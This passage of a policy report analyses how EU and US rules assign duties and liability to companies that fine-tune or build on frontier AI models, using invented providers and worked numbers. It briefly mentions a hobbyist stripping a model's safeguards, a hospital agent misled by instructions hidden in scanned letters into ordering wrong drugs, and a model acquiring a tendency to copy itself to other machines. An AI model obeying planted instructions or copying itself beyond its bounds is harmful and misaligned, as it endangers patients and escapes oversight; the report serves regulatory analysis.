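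CERRE explains that a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The new provider then has to carry out a new assessment, though general EU guidance on product safety suggests that the provider need not repeat tests on unaffected parts.

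The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

None of this affects companies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The first, on quality management, appeared only in October.

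### Why "high-risk" mostly means sensitive uses

The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether someone can get a loan. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the wider areas, including biometrics, law enforcement, migration and the courts. People can lose a job, a visa or their freedom because of a faulty system in one of these areas, which is a good reason to regulate such systems, but a CV sorter does not help anyone build a weapon.

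The Act can also miss a dangerous product. If the two people publish their uncensored model as a general chatbot, Article 25 does not apply to them, because they have not given it a purpose on the high-risk list. The list does cover some dangerous systems. It includes those that keep a power grid or a railway safe, and an attacker who took control of one could cause very large harm.

The EU deals with frontier risks mainly through its rules for models. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the high-risk rules concern an agent's safety for its intended use, while the underlying model's autonomy and tool use can help the Commission decide that the model has systemic risk. So if Dogwood gives the discharge agent access to outside networks, duties for systemic risk stay with Birch, or pass to Cedar if Cedar has crossed the one-third compute line.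 Dogwood would have duties under the high-risk rules if, for example, the agent counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

A regulator concerned with frontier risks could still use the method of Article 25, which moves duties to whoever takes a product beyond what its maker assessed. The regulator would have to replace the article's list of sensitive purposes with one of dangerous abilities and missing safeguards.

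### Modifications that are hard to classify

Any such regulator would also inherit the problems that CERRE identifies in the EU's rules. In one of its examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the personnel department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

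- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Lowering a hiring system's cut-off can change who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. How much customers have to reassess after such a change depends largely on how broadly the vendor described the system in its first assessment. A vendor that anticipates many changes does more work at the start but leaves its customers less to reassess later.

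Changing one system can also affect others that depend on it. For example, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. An anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm, both from other vendors, use that score to set their level of caution. The first vendor recalibrates its system as planned, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other vendors tested their products with the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Judged separately, none of the systems has undergone a substantial modification.

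General-purpose systems raise a more basic difficulty because nobody assessed them for a particular purpose. A company might license an office assistant for all its staff, and its recruiters might gradually start using it to compare candidates. An agent could start sorting applications as part of a larger task without anyone deciding that it should. Article 25 applies to a person who changed the system's purpose, and in these cases there may be no such person.

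The Act also does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change. CERRE adds that a series of small updates could add up to a large one and suggests checking for this periodically. Otherwise, it wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. That view is reasonable, but CERRE members such as Apple and Microsoft have an interest in it, and they supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

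Official guidance is late. *Article 96* of the AI Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines this year. As of early December, neither of the two sets required by Article 96 on these topics appears to have come out.

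The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later documents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on another of the promised documents, a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

The Commission has, however, published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in much the same way. CERRE recommends the draft guidance's method of checking whether a software update opens new routes for an attack, or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. This is a more useful starting point for a regulator of frontier risks than a list of sensitive jobs.

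### Classes of change in aviation and medicine

Regulators of aircraft and medicines have long sorted changes by their likely effect on safety. Williams and colleagues explain that in the EU and Britain, a drug company only has to notify the authority of a minor change to an approved medicine, but needs approval before making a change that could affect the medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that wants to sell a generic version must show that the generic is equivalent to the original. In the United States, for example, it needs evidence that the active ingredient, strength and form are the same.

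Aviation's supplemental type certificates follow a similar principle. The table pairs changes in both industries with AI changes that a regulator might treat similarly.

| Change | What the company must do | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a medicine's label | Notify the authority | Dogwood changes the layout of its letters |
| Significantly changing a medicine's formula | Get approval before selling it | Cedar retrains the model on new data |
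| Fitting new wingtips to an aircraft | Test the effect on the whole aircraft and get a supplemental certificate | Dogwood lets the agent place orders without a doctor |
| Redesigning flight-control software | Possibly get an entirely new certificate | Cedar turns the model into a general-purpose agent |

In both industries, the cost of a change does not affect how it is classified. A new ingredient may require a full review even if it is cheaper than the old one. The company that makes the change must also produce the evidence.

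The comparison works less well in two respects. Aviation and medicines authorities can compare a changed product with the one they approved, but neither the EU nor California approves frontier models before release. Williams and colleagues present renewed approval as an option only if governments first adopt an approval system. A change to an AI model can also look minor and still be dangerous, so an authority would have to test the changed model to classify the change.

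### Staying within the upstream developer's safety case

A safety case could provide the baseline that is missing from AI regulation. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could meet its duty by showing that its version stays within the limits of the safety case written for the original model. This might work as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Birch states what its argument depends on. For example, the model solves no more than 20% of a set of difficult cyberattack tasks and refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests.
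2. Birch modifies its own model as customers might. The best agent it can build solves 12% of the tasks, which leaves a margin of eight points for improvements it has not thought of.
3. Birch tells its customers which changes it has tested and where the margin ends.
4. Cedar and Dogwood run the same tests on the modified product.
5. If the results are within the limits, they record the change and rely on Birch's safety case. If not, they need additional safeguards or a safety case of their own.

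Under this rule, changes with small effects would pass and changes with large effects would lead to a review. An expensive modification that only improved the agent's French would pass, while a cheap one that removed its refusals would be reviewed. Cedar would also not have to write a complete safety case.

The tests would need enough tasks to show clearly whether a model is under the limit. Suppose Cedar's version solves 7 of 50 cyberattack tasks, or 14%. That is under the 20% limit, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26%, so the true rate could be above the limit. If the model solved 70 of 500 tasks, the interval would be about 11% to 17%, entirely below the limit.

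Cedar could get a low score by testing the model with a poor scaffold or too few tokens, so the authority or Birch would need to set the test conditions in advance.

Williams and colleagues think crossing such a limit is likely to be a good sign of some risks, but a company can find out whether it has crossed one only after making the change. If Cedar intends to publish a model's weights, it must run the tests first, because it cannot take the model back afterwards.

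The limits also cover only the dangers Birch considered. If Birch tested for cyberattacks and weapons but not for a model's tendency to copy itself to other machines, a modified model could acquire that tendency and still pass every test. Birch would also decide how wide the limits are, and generous limits would make its model more attractive to build on. If it set them narrowly, most of the testing would fall to its customers, much as it does after a narrow first assessment under the EU's rules. An authority would have to review the limits before letting thousands of modifiers rely on them.

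### Self-assessment and missing information

The procedure can miss providers that weaken safeguards by accident. Suppose training on Cedar's discharge letters weakens the model's refusals and Cedar does not notice. Cedar has not knowingly altered a safeguard, it used little compute, its model is no better at dangerous tasks, and Birch has said nothing. Cedar can truthfully answer no to the second and third questions for as long as it avoids testing the model.

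Now suppose a competitor makes the same change, tests it and finds that refusals have fallen from 98% to 80%. It has reason to believe the change is dangerous, so if it goes ahead it must register and reduce the risk. It has more duties than the first company because it was careful enough to test.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their third question leaves the judgement to the modifier, and they consider this flexibility necessary because modifications vary so much and the techniques change quickly. This fairly answers the complaint that the rule is vague, but modifiers would still benefit from ignorance. A legislature could fix that with small additions. The law could hold modifiers responsible for what a reasonably careful modifier would have known, so that skipping a cheap and widely available test would count against Cedar. It could also require everyone who modifies a regulated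 model to run one standard test of refusals before and after. This would place a light duty on more companies, and Birch could run the test itself for customers who train on its servers.

Birch's results would also help with the third question. Once Birch tells Cedar that refusals have dropped, Cedar can no longer say that it had no reason for concern. However, Birch might protect itself by warning everyone. If Birch stated in its licence that any fine-tuning may create an unacceptable risk, the first warning sign would apply to every customer, and the authority could no longer use it to distinguish between them. The authority could prevent this by counting only warnings that identify a particular kind of change and give evidence for it.

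A modifier that wants to comply may lack the information to do so. Cedar cannot stay within a safety case it has never seen, and it cannot tell how far refusals have fallen without Birch's original results or access to the original model. Article 25's duty to share documentation, failure modes and test access would be a useful addition to a frontier law, but the law should omit the exception for developers that prohibited the change. Many upstream developers already forbid customers to circumvent safety features. If such a ban ended the duty to help, Birch could refuse to cooperate exactly when someone had weakened its safeguards and had to repair them.

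Even in the EU, the exception's effect is uncertain. CERRE notes that the Act does not settle what form the prohibition must take or whether technical measures must back it up. A separate paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exception, requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing what help they will give to the provider of a high-risk system.

Birch has reason to withhold some information, since a list of the ways its safeguards fail would help an attacker. Birch or a public testing institute could instead keep the test questions secret, run them on Cedar's version and report only whether it passed. If Cedar had downloaded the weights, it would have to submit a copy of its version.

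People who want a dangerous model will not answer the three questions honestly, but the second question would at least give the authority something simple to prove. Someone who advertises a regulated model as "uncensored" has plainly altered its safeguards on purpose, so the authority could order a public model library to take it down without first measuring anyone's compute or waiting for harm. The authority could do little about copies people had already downloaded.

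## Comparing the criteria on one set of invented providers

Each criterion covers some risky providers and leaves out others. A regulator could compare the criteria by applying them all to the same group of providers. The seven providers below and their finances are invented. Six of them use a model that Birch trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released with open weights. The other, a coding company, started from another developer's open-weight model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

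| Provider | What it does | Training it adds (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly research budget | Monthly EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app | Offers Birch's model unchanged | 0 | $900 million | $60 million | 60 million |
| Legal firm | Fine-tunes the model on contracts | 3 × 10²⁰ | $600 million | $5 million | 4,000 |
| Coding company | Retrains the smaller model on software | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $700 million | 3 million |
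| Hobbyist | Removes the safeguards and publishes the result | 3 × 10²⁰ | None | $300 | Unknown |
| Agent builder | Lets the model operate customers' computers | 0 | $6 million | $2 million | 20,000 |
| Office-software company | Trains the model further in two runs | 6 × 10²⁵, twice | $3 billion | $1.4 billion | 12 million |
| Biology firm | Fine-tunes the model on virus research | 10²¹ | $8 million | $3 million | 500 |

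Suppose thorough testing would show that the homework app and the legal firm add almost nothing to frontier risk, while the other five providers add enough to need attention. The regulator does not have these results, so it has to choose using facts like those in the table.

The comparison uses five criteria:

- the EU's one-third rule for modifiers;
- California's SB 53, which requires 10²⁶ operations and, for the heavier duties, more than $500 million in revenue;
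- Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending;
- a threshold of 45 million monthly EU users, applied here to any AI product;
- the procedure from Williams and colleagues, which asks whether a modifier knowingly altered safeguards or has other reasons to believe it created an unacceptable risk. Here, the law is assumed to regulate original models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Provider | One third | SB 53 | $1 billion | 45 million users | Safeguards or reason to believe |
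|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app | No | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Legal firm | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Coding company | **Yes** | No | No | No | No |
| Hobbyist | Probably not | Probably not | No | No | **Yes** |
| Agent builder | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Office-software company | Unclear | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | **Yes** |
| Biology firm | No | Probably not | No | No | Unclear |

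No criterion clearly selects more than two of the five risky providers. The one-third rule and the safeguards procedure work best as a pair, because together they select the coding company, the hobbyist and the office-software company, and neither harmless provider. Adding the other three criteria selects only one more provider, the homework app, which is harmless.

### Results under the compute rules

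The coding company's figures closely match the estimates for Cursor's Composer 2, so it gets the same results. Its compute is far above the one-third threshold but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

One third of Birch's compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each of the office-software company's runs is below that, but together they come to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 60% of Birch's compute. The European Commission's guidelines do not specify whether to add the runs together. They do tell providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when judging whether it has systemic risk, which is an argument for adding the runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would also count all of a project's compute.

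Even one run is close to the threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a run that the company reports in good faith as 6 × 10²⁵ could have used as much as 7.8 × 10²⁵.

The answer is clearer under California's law. The company has itself used more than 10²⁶ operations and has $3 billion in revenue, so it is a large frontier developer. It could qualify during the first run, because AGORA's copy of the statute also covers a person who "intends to use" that much computing power. But if the company used the two runs to train separate copies of Birch's model, its training of each copy would fall below both the Californian and EU thresholds.

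The three light fine-tuners are "probably not" under SB 53 because a court could count Birch's compute towards theirs, although this is unlikely. If a court did, the legal firm would have enough revenue to be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a full safety plan because of about $300 worth of training.

The EU might still cover the hobbyist, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator and the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ is stricter. Under it, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The AI Act's definition of making a model available also requires a commercial activity, even if the model is free, so the hobbyist could argue that the definition does not apply.

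### Results under the size rules and the safeguards procedure

The $1 billion threshold covers only the office-software company, and only if its accounts show enough covered spending. If $500 million of its research budget went to ordinary product features, its covered spending would fall to $900 million, below the threshold. Lawmakers could combine this threshold with SB 53's compute test, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and require a company to pass either or both. Neither version would change the result here, because the office-software company passes both tests and no other provider passes either. Two measures of scale will often select the same companies, so a second criterion is more useful if it measures something else.

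The user threshold selects only the homework app. The Digital Services Act itself might not cover even that, however many pupils used it, because its rules for very large services apply only to online platforms and search engines. Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules* reports that the Commission brought those three services under the rules in August 2026, after they declared that they had enough users. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine.

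The procedure from Williams and colleagues covers the hobbyist because they deliberately removed safeguards. It covers the office-software company because each run used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the suggested warning sign for compute. It excludes the homework app because the app uses Birch's model unchanged, and the coding company because its base model is below the assumed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

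The result for the biology firm depends on what it knows. Its customers pay for a model that is better at virus research, so the firm must know that the model has improved. But it may have tested the model only on harmless laboratory tasks, and it could argue that the results are not evidence about weapons.

The agent builder is harder to judge. Its scaffolding counts as a modification, but none of the three warning signs covers access to computers. The builder would have reason for concern if Birch had warned against this use, or if tests showed that the complete agent was much better at cyberattacks than the original model. Otherwise, it could plausibly say that it knew of no unacceptable risk.

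Some of the other criteria that Williams and colleagues list would help with these two. A rule for models released into open-ended environments would probably cover the agent builder. A rule based on how much the cost of running the model has increased might also cover it if the agent makes many attempts at each task, although the relationship between running costs and risk is not well established. The rule on weapons data could cover the biology firm if officials could classify its data. A rule for everyone who controls a model's weights would not distinguish between these seven providers if each ran its own copy.

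### How many harmless providers a test selects

In a real population, harmless providers like the legal firm would vastly outnumber the risky ones. Suppose there are 50,000 downstream providers, of which 50 are dangerous. A test finds 80% of the dangerous providers and wrongly selects 2% of the others:

- Dangerous providers found: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- Harmless providers selected: 49,950 × 0.02 = 999

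The authority has 1,039 providers to review, and only about one in 26 is dangerous. If the test wrongly selected 0.2% instead, it would still find 40 dangerous providers but would select only about 100 harmless ones. Suppose a specialist can complete 22 reviews a year.

| | 2% wrongly selected | 0.2% wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous providers found | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous providers missed | 10 | 10 |
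| Harmless providers selected | 999 | About 100 |
| Share of selected providers that are dangerous | 3.8% | 29% |
| Specialists needed to review them all in a year | 47 | 6 or 7 |

With a 2% error rate, the authority wrongly selects about 1,000 of the nearly 50,000 harmless providers. At that error rate, finding all 50 dangerous providers would raise their share of those selected to only 4.8%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure because so few providers are dangerous, and a test that selected nobody would be right about 99.9% of providers while missing every dangerous one.

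The result also depends on how common dangerous providers are, which nobody knows. If 500 providers were dangerous, the test with the 2% error rate would find 400 of them and wrongly select 990 others, so 29% of those selected would be dangerous. A regulator could therefore justify a broader rule if incidents or test results suggested that dangerous modifications were more common than it had thought.

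### Combining criteria in stages

An authority can reduce false alarms by screening in stages. It could first ask providers a few simple questions, then require standard tests from those selected, and send only those with worrying results to specialists. Suppose the standard tests and the specialist review each flag 90% of the dangerous providers that reach them and clear 90% of the harmless ones. The table compares a narrow set of first questions, with the same error rates as before, with a wider set that selects 96% of the dangerous providers and 10% of the harmless ones.

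| Providers still selected after | Narrow: dangerous | Narrow: harmless | Wide: dangerous | Wide: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First questions | 40 | 999 | 48 | 4,995 |
| Standard tests | 36 | 100 | 43 | 500 |
| Specialist review | 32 | 10 | 39 | 50 |

With the narrow questions, the standard tests clear 899 harmless providers and wrongly clear four dangerous ones, or about 225 harmless providers for each dangerous one. The specialist review clears another 90 harmless providers and wrongly clears between three and four more dangerous ones, or about 25 harmless providers for each dangerous one. After the review, the authority has missed 18 of the 50 dangerous providers, up from 10 after the first questions.

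Whether a stage is worth this loss depends on what the tests and reviews cost. Suppose a standard test costs $1,000 and a specialist review costs $50,000. Testing all 1,039 providers and then reviewing only the 136 that remain would save about $44 million compared with reviewing them all, but the authority would select 32 dangerous providers instead of 36. Using unrounded figures, it would save about $12 million for each additional dangerous provider it missed.

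If a missed provider had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage that the duties would have prevented, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the testing stage would be barely worth having. At a 2% chance, the expected loss would be $20 million, so the authority should pay for the extra reviews. These probabilities are guesses, but the calculation shows why a regulator should accept more false alarms for mass-casualty weapons than for smaller harms.

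Using the wide first questions helps identify seven additional dangerous providers, but it also requires about 4,000 more standard tests and 400 more specialist reviews. A wide first stage is a good choice if the standard tests are cheap, but a regulator that skipped those tests and sent everyone straight to specialists would give them over 5,000 cases to review.

These calculations assume that errors at one stage are independent of errors at the other. If the first questions and the tests both rely on the provider's own account, a provider that lies at the first stage can lie again at the second. Legitimate vaccine researchers might also look suspicious at both stages, so the second would clear fewer of them than expected. The two stages should therefore use different evidence, such as a declaration first and then a measurement of the model's behaviour.

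For the seven invented providers, the first stage could ask whether a provider has:

- added more than a third of the original compute, counting all its training runs together;
- knowingly weakened a safeguard;
- let a model operate other people's computers without approval for important actions;
- trained a model on data about dangerous pathogens.

A yes to any question would move a provider to the next stage. These questions select all five risky providers and neither of the other two. This result is not evidence of the questions' error rates, since anyone can write questions to fit seven known cases. In a real population, the third question alone might select thousands of harmless agents.

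The four questions have some practical advantages. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether a company can tell before training or release if the law will cover it, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can check it. Those are good requirements for a first stage. A provider can normally answer all the questions before release, and an authority could check many of the answers against cloud bills, product settings or the model's public description.

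The second stage would measure what the changes did. The coding and office-software companies would run cyberattack tests, the biology firm would test for dangerous uses of viruses, and the agent builder would test its complete product with its tools connected. Providers that trained a model would also compare its refusals with the original model's. Company size could then help decide who pays for a full review.

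The authority should be able to act without waiting for the hobbyist to fail a second test. Officials can already see that the hobbyist removed the safeguards and published the resulting model, which people could copy while officials waited for scores. Skipping the second test here saves time and adds few false alarms. The security firm could follow the normal route because its model is on offline machines, so a delay would not let copies spread.

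The authority would also struggle to learn how many dangerous providers the first stage had missed. The narrow questions would leave 10 among the 48,961 unselected providers. If officials tested 500 of these at random, they would have about a 10% chance of including at least one dangerous provider. They would need to test about 12,700 for a 95% chance. Random checks could reveal a very poor first stage, but finding no dangerous providers in a few hundred checks would be weak evidence that the questions worked. The authority should therefore also be able to test any provider after a credible warning or incident report, whatever its first-stage answers were.

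## Assigning responsibility after harm has occurred

Some dangerous providers will fall outside whatever criteria a regulator chooses. Suppose Cedar trains Birch's model for a day, which makes it slightly more likely to obey instructions it finds in documents. Dogwood then lets the resulting agent order drugs overnight. Neither company meets the regulator's criteria. An attacker hides an instruction in scanned letters, and the agent orders the wrong drugs in a dozen hospitals, seriously harming many patients.

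The authority may be unable to fine anyone, because no company broke a duty. The patients can still sue, but a company that never had to test its model or keep records may have little evidence for their lawyers to use.

### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that:

- the company owed the patient a duty to take reasonable care;
- it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken;
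- this failure caused the injury, which was a foreseeable kind of result;
- the injury is one that the law compensates.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, the company can be liable however careful it was. In the United States, product liability often differs less from negligence, because courts judging a design commonly ask whether a safer one was reasonable. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

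Either way, the patient faces several companies that can blame one another.

| Company | What the patient might argue | What the company might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | It knew that fine-tuning could weaken the model and gave no warning | The model it released ignored hidden instructions |
| Cedar | It never tested how its training had changed the model | It did not know that the model would order drugs |
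| Dogwood | It let the agent place orders without a doctor | Birch's published tests suggested that the model was safe |
| Elm Hospital | It left the agent running with nobody watching | It followed Dogwood's instructions |

Elm has the letters, Dogwood has the settings, Cedar has the training data, and Birch has the original model. Suppose the experts cannot repeat the event exactly. They estimate a 40% chance that Cedar's training caused it, a 35% chance that Dogwood's software did, and a 25% chance that the fault was already in Birch's model. American civil courts normally require a plaintiff to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The patient could therefore lose against each company, even though one of them certainly caused it. Courts sometimes make the defendants prove that they didn't cause the harm, but usually only if all of them were careless.

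The patient's position is better if the harm needed both Cedar's training and Dogwood's software, because each was a cause. Cedar would argue that it could not have foreseen what Dogwood would do with the model. Both might also say that the attacker alone was responsible. But hidden instructions are a well-known way to attack agents, so Dogwood would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

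The EU has tried to remove several of these difficulties. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products could foreseeably affect it and whether it can keep learning after its release.

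Three of the companies could be liable for the discharge agent:

- Dogwood is the manufacturer of the finished agent, and is also liable for defects in the components it built in.
- Cedar is the manufacturer of the model it sold to Dogwood.
- Birch is liable if its original model was a defective component that made the agent defective. A component maker escapes if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received.

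Elm only uses the agent, so a patient would normally have to sue Elm under other national law. For the rest, the patient no longer has to choose between the 40%, 35% and 25% explanations, because if the agent was defective, Dogwood is liable whichever one is true.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. It is not liable if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not affect. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. For AI systems, the AI Act's definition of substantial modification may apply instead. The fallback test does not depend on compute, so Cedar's day of training could count as a substantial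 modification even though it is far below the Commission's one-third threshold.

The words "outside the manufacturer's control" could matter a great deal for fine-tuning. A change is within Birch's control if Birch authorises or consents to it. If Cedar trained the model through Birch's interface, a patient could argue that Birch had authorised the change. If that argument succeeded, Birch could no longer defend itself by showing that the defect arose after release. Birch would have a better defence if Cedar had downloaded the weights, unless a court read the licence as consent. The Directive says that making it technically possible to connect products is not consent, but it does not mention fine-tuning services.

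Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. That may protect the two people who published a model without safeguards, although the exemption describes shared source code and does not mention weights. A company that built their model into a commercial product would still be liable for its defects.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, a patient can claim the full amount from any of them under what is called joint and several liability. The company that pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, and countries cannot cap the amount.

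Patients also get help with evidence:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can understand, and protects trade secrets.
3. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
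4. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can contest every presumption. Safety rules may help patients more once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A patient injured by such an agent, or by one without the logs the law requires, could use the breach to establish a presumption of defect.

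### Harm outside the Directive, and the state of national law

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. If an AI agent destroyed $1 billion of hospital equipment without hurting anyone, the event could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but the hospitals would have no claim under these rules. The Directive also does not treat information as a product, so it is uncertain whether victims could sue over a model's written advice on making a weapon.

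Harm during testing is another gap, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, and that one of them wanted it to cover testing and development. Centre-right members opposed a new law and said the AI Act was enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

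The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that date, but a correction in May added those marketed on the 9th itself (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Older products generally stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

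A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, patients may have to rely on its older law, which courts should interpret in line with the new rules as far as they can.

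National laws will also differ on some points, including a defence that could be important for hidden faults in frontier models. Companies can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) notes that Germany and several other countries have kept this defence, while Finland's draft omits it.

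### Contracts and federal proposals in the United States

The United States has no equivalent national law. State courts decide most injury claims, and companies use contracts to settle who ultimately pays. Birch might require an indemnity from Cedar, which is a promise to cover Birch's losses from any claim that results from Cedar's changes. Birch might also cap its own liability to Cedar at a year's fees. Cedar might then ask Dogwood for a similar indemnity. These contracts can shift the cost down the chain even if a court puts most of the blame on Birch.

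These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them, so an injured patient can usually still sue Birch. Customers also sign contracts, which can leave them with the losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. An indemnity also covers losses only up to the amount the company providing it can pay.

European companies can also shift costs among themselves. A small software maker can get the company that uses its component to agree not to seek repayment, and the EU rules require courts to respect that agreement. Germany and Slovakia left this provision out of their drafts, in Germany's case because the government thought ordinary contract law was sufficient. Reed Smith advises companies to specify in their contracts who must supply security updates and share the information needed to defend a claim.

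The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, including those between developers and deployers, would be unenforceable.

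A deployer could also ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This is simple with two companies, but with three, the result could depend on which one counts as the developer. If Dogwood were a deployer and Birch the developer, Dogwood could probably leave the case, but if the court treated Cedar as the developer of the modified model and Cedar were bankrupt, Dogwood would have to stay.

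The bill has made little visible progress. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Republicans also disagree among themselves about liability, judging by S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026).

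### Protection from liability for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving developers less liability in return for more oversight. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but not from claims under consumer protection or civil rights law.

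Ball expects government regulators to adapt too slowly to frontier AI. Several private bodies could try different technical standards and compete on cost, while the government oversaw them and guarded against a race to the bottom. Protection from liability would give developers a reason to spend money on safety before anyone is hurt, which might include monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick.

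The main objection is that many frontier risks come from misuse, and the person who misuses a model can rarely pay for the harm. Suppose a customer with $20,000 in savings uses Birch's certified model in an attack that causes $500 million of damage. The protection would prevent victims from trying to prove that Birch had been careless, so they would recover almost nothing, even if Birch could have prevented the attack more cheaply than anyone else. They might sue a company like Dogwood instead, if its product had played a part and it had no protection of its own.

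Ball could answer that certification would require the cheap precaution. Victims would then depend on how strict the private body was, and a developer could choose a lenient one if the government's oversight failed. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by withdrawing the protection from developers that broke the standard, or by making certified developers pay into a fund for victims. Open-weight models are a further difficulty because developers often cannot monitor their use, and Ball calls the solution unclear.

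### Damages shared among three companies

Suppose the patients' damages in the drug-ordering case come to $100 million. The court finds Birch 20% responsible, Cedar 50% and Dogwood 30%, and clears Elm. Birch has billions of dollars, Dogwood has $80 million and Cedar has $5 million. The table shows who pays under different arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Patients receive |
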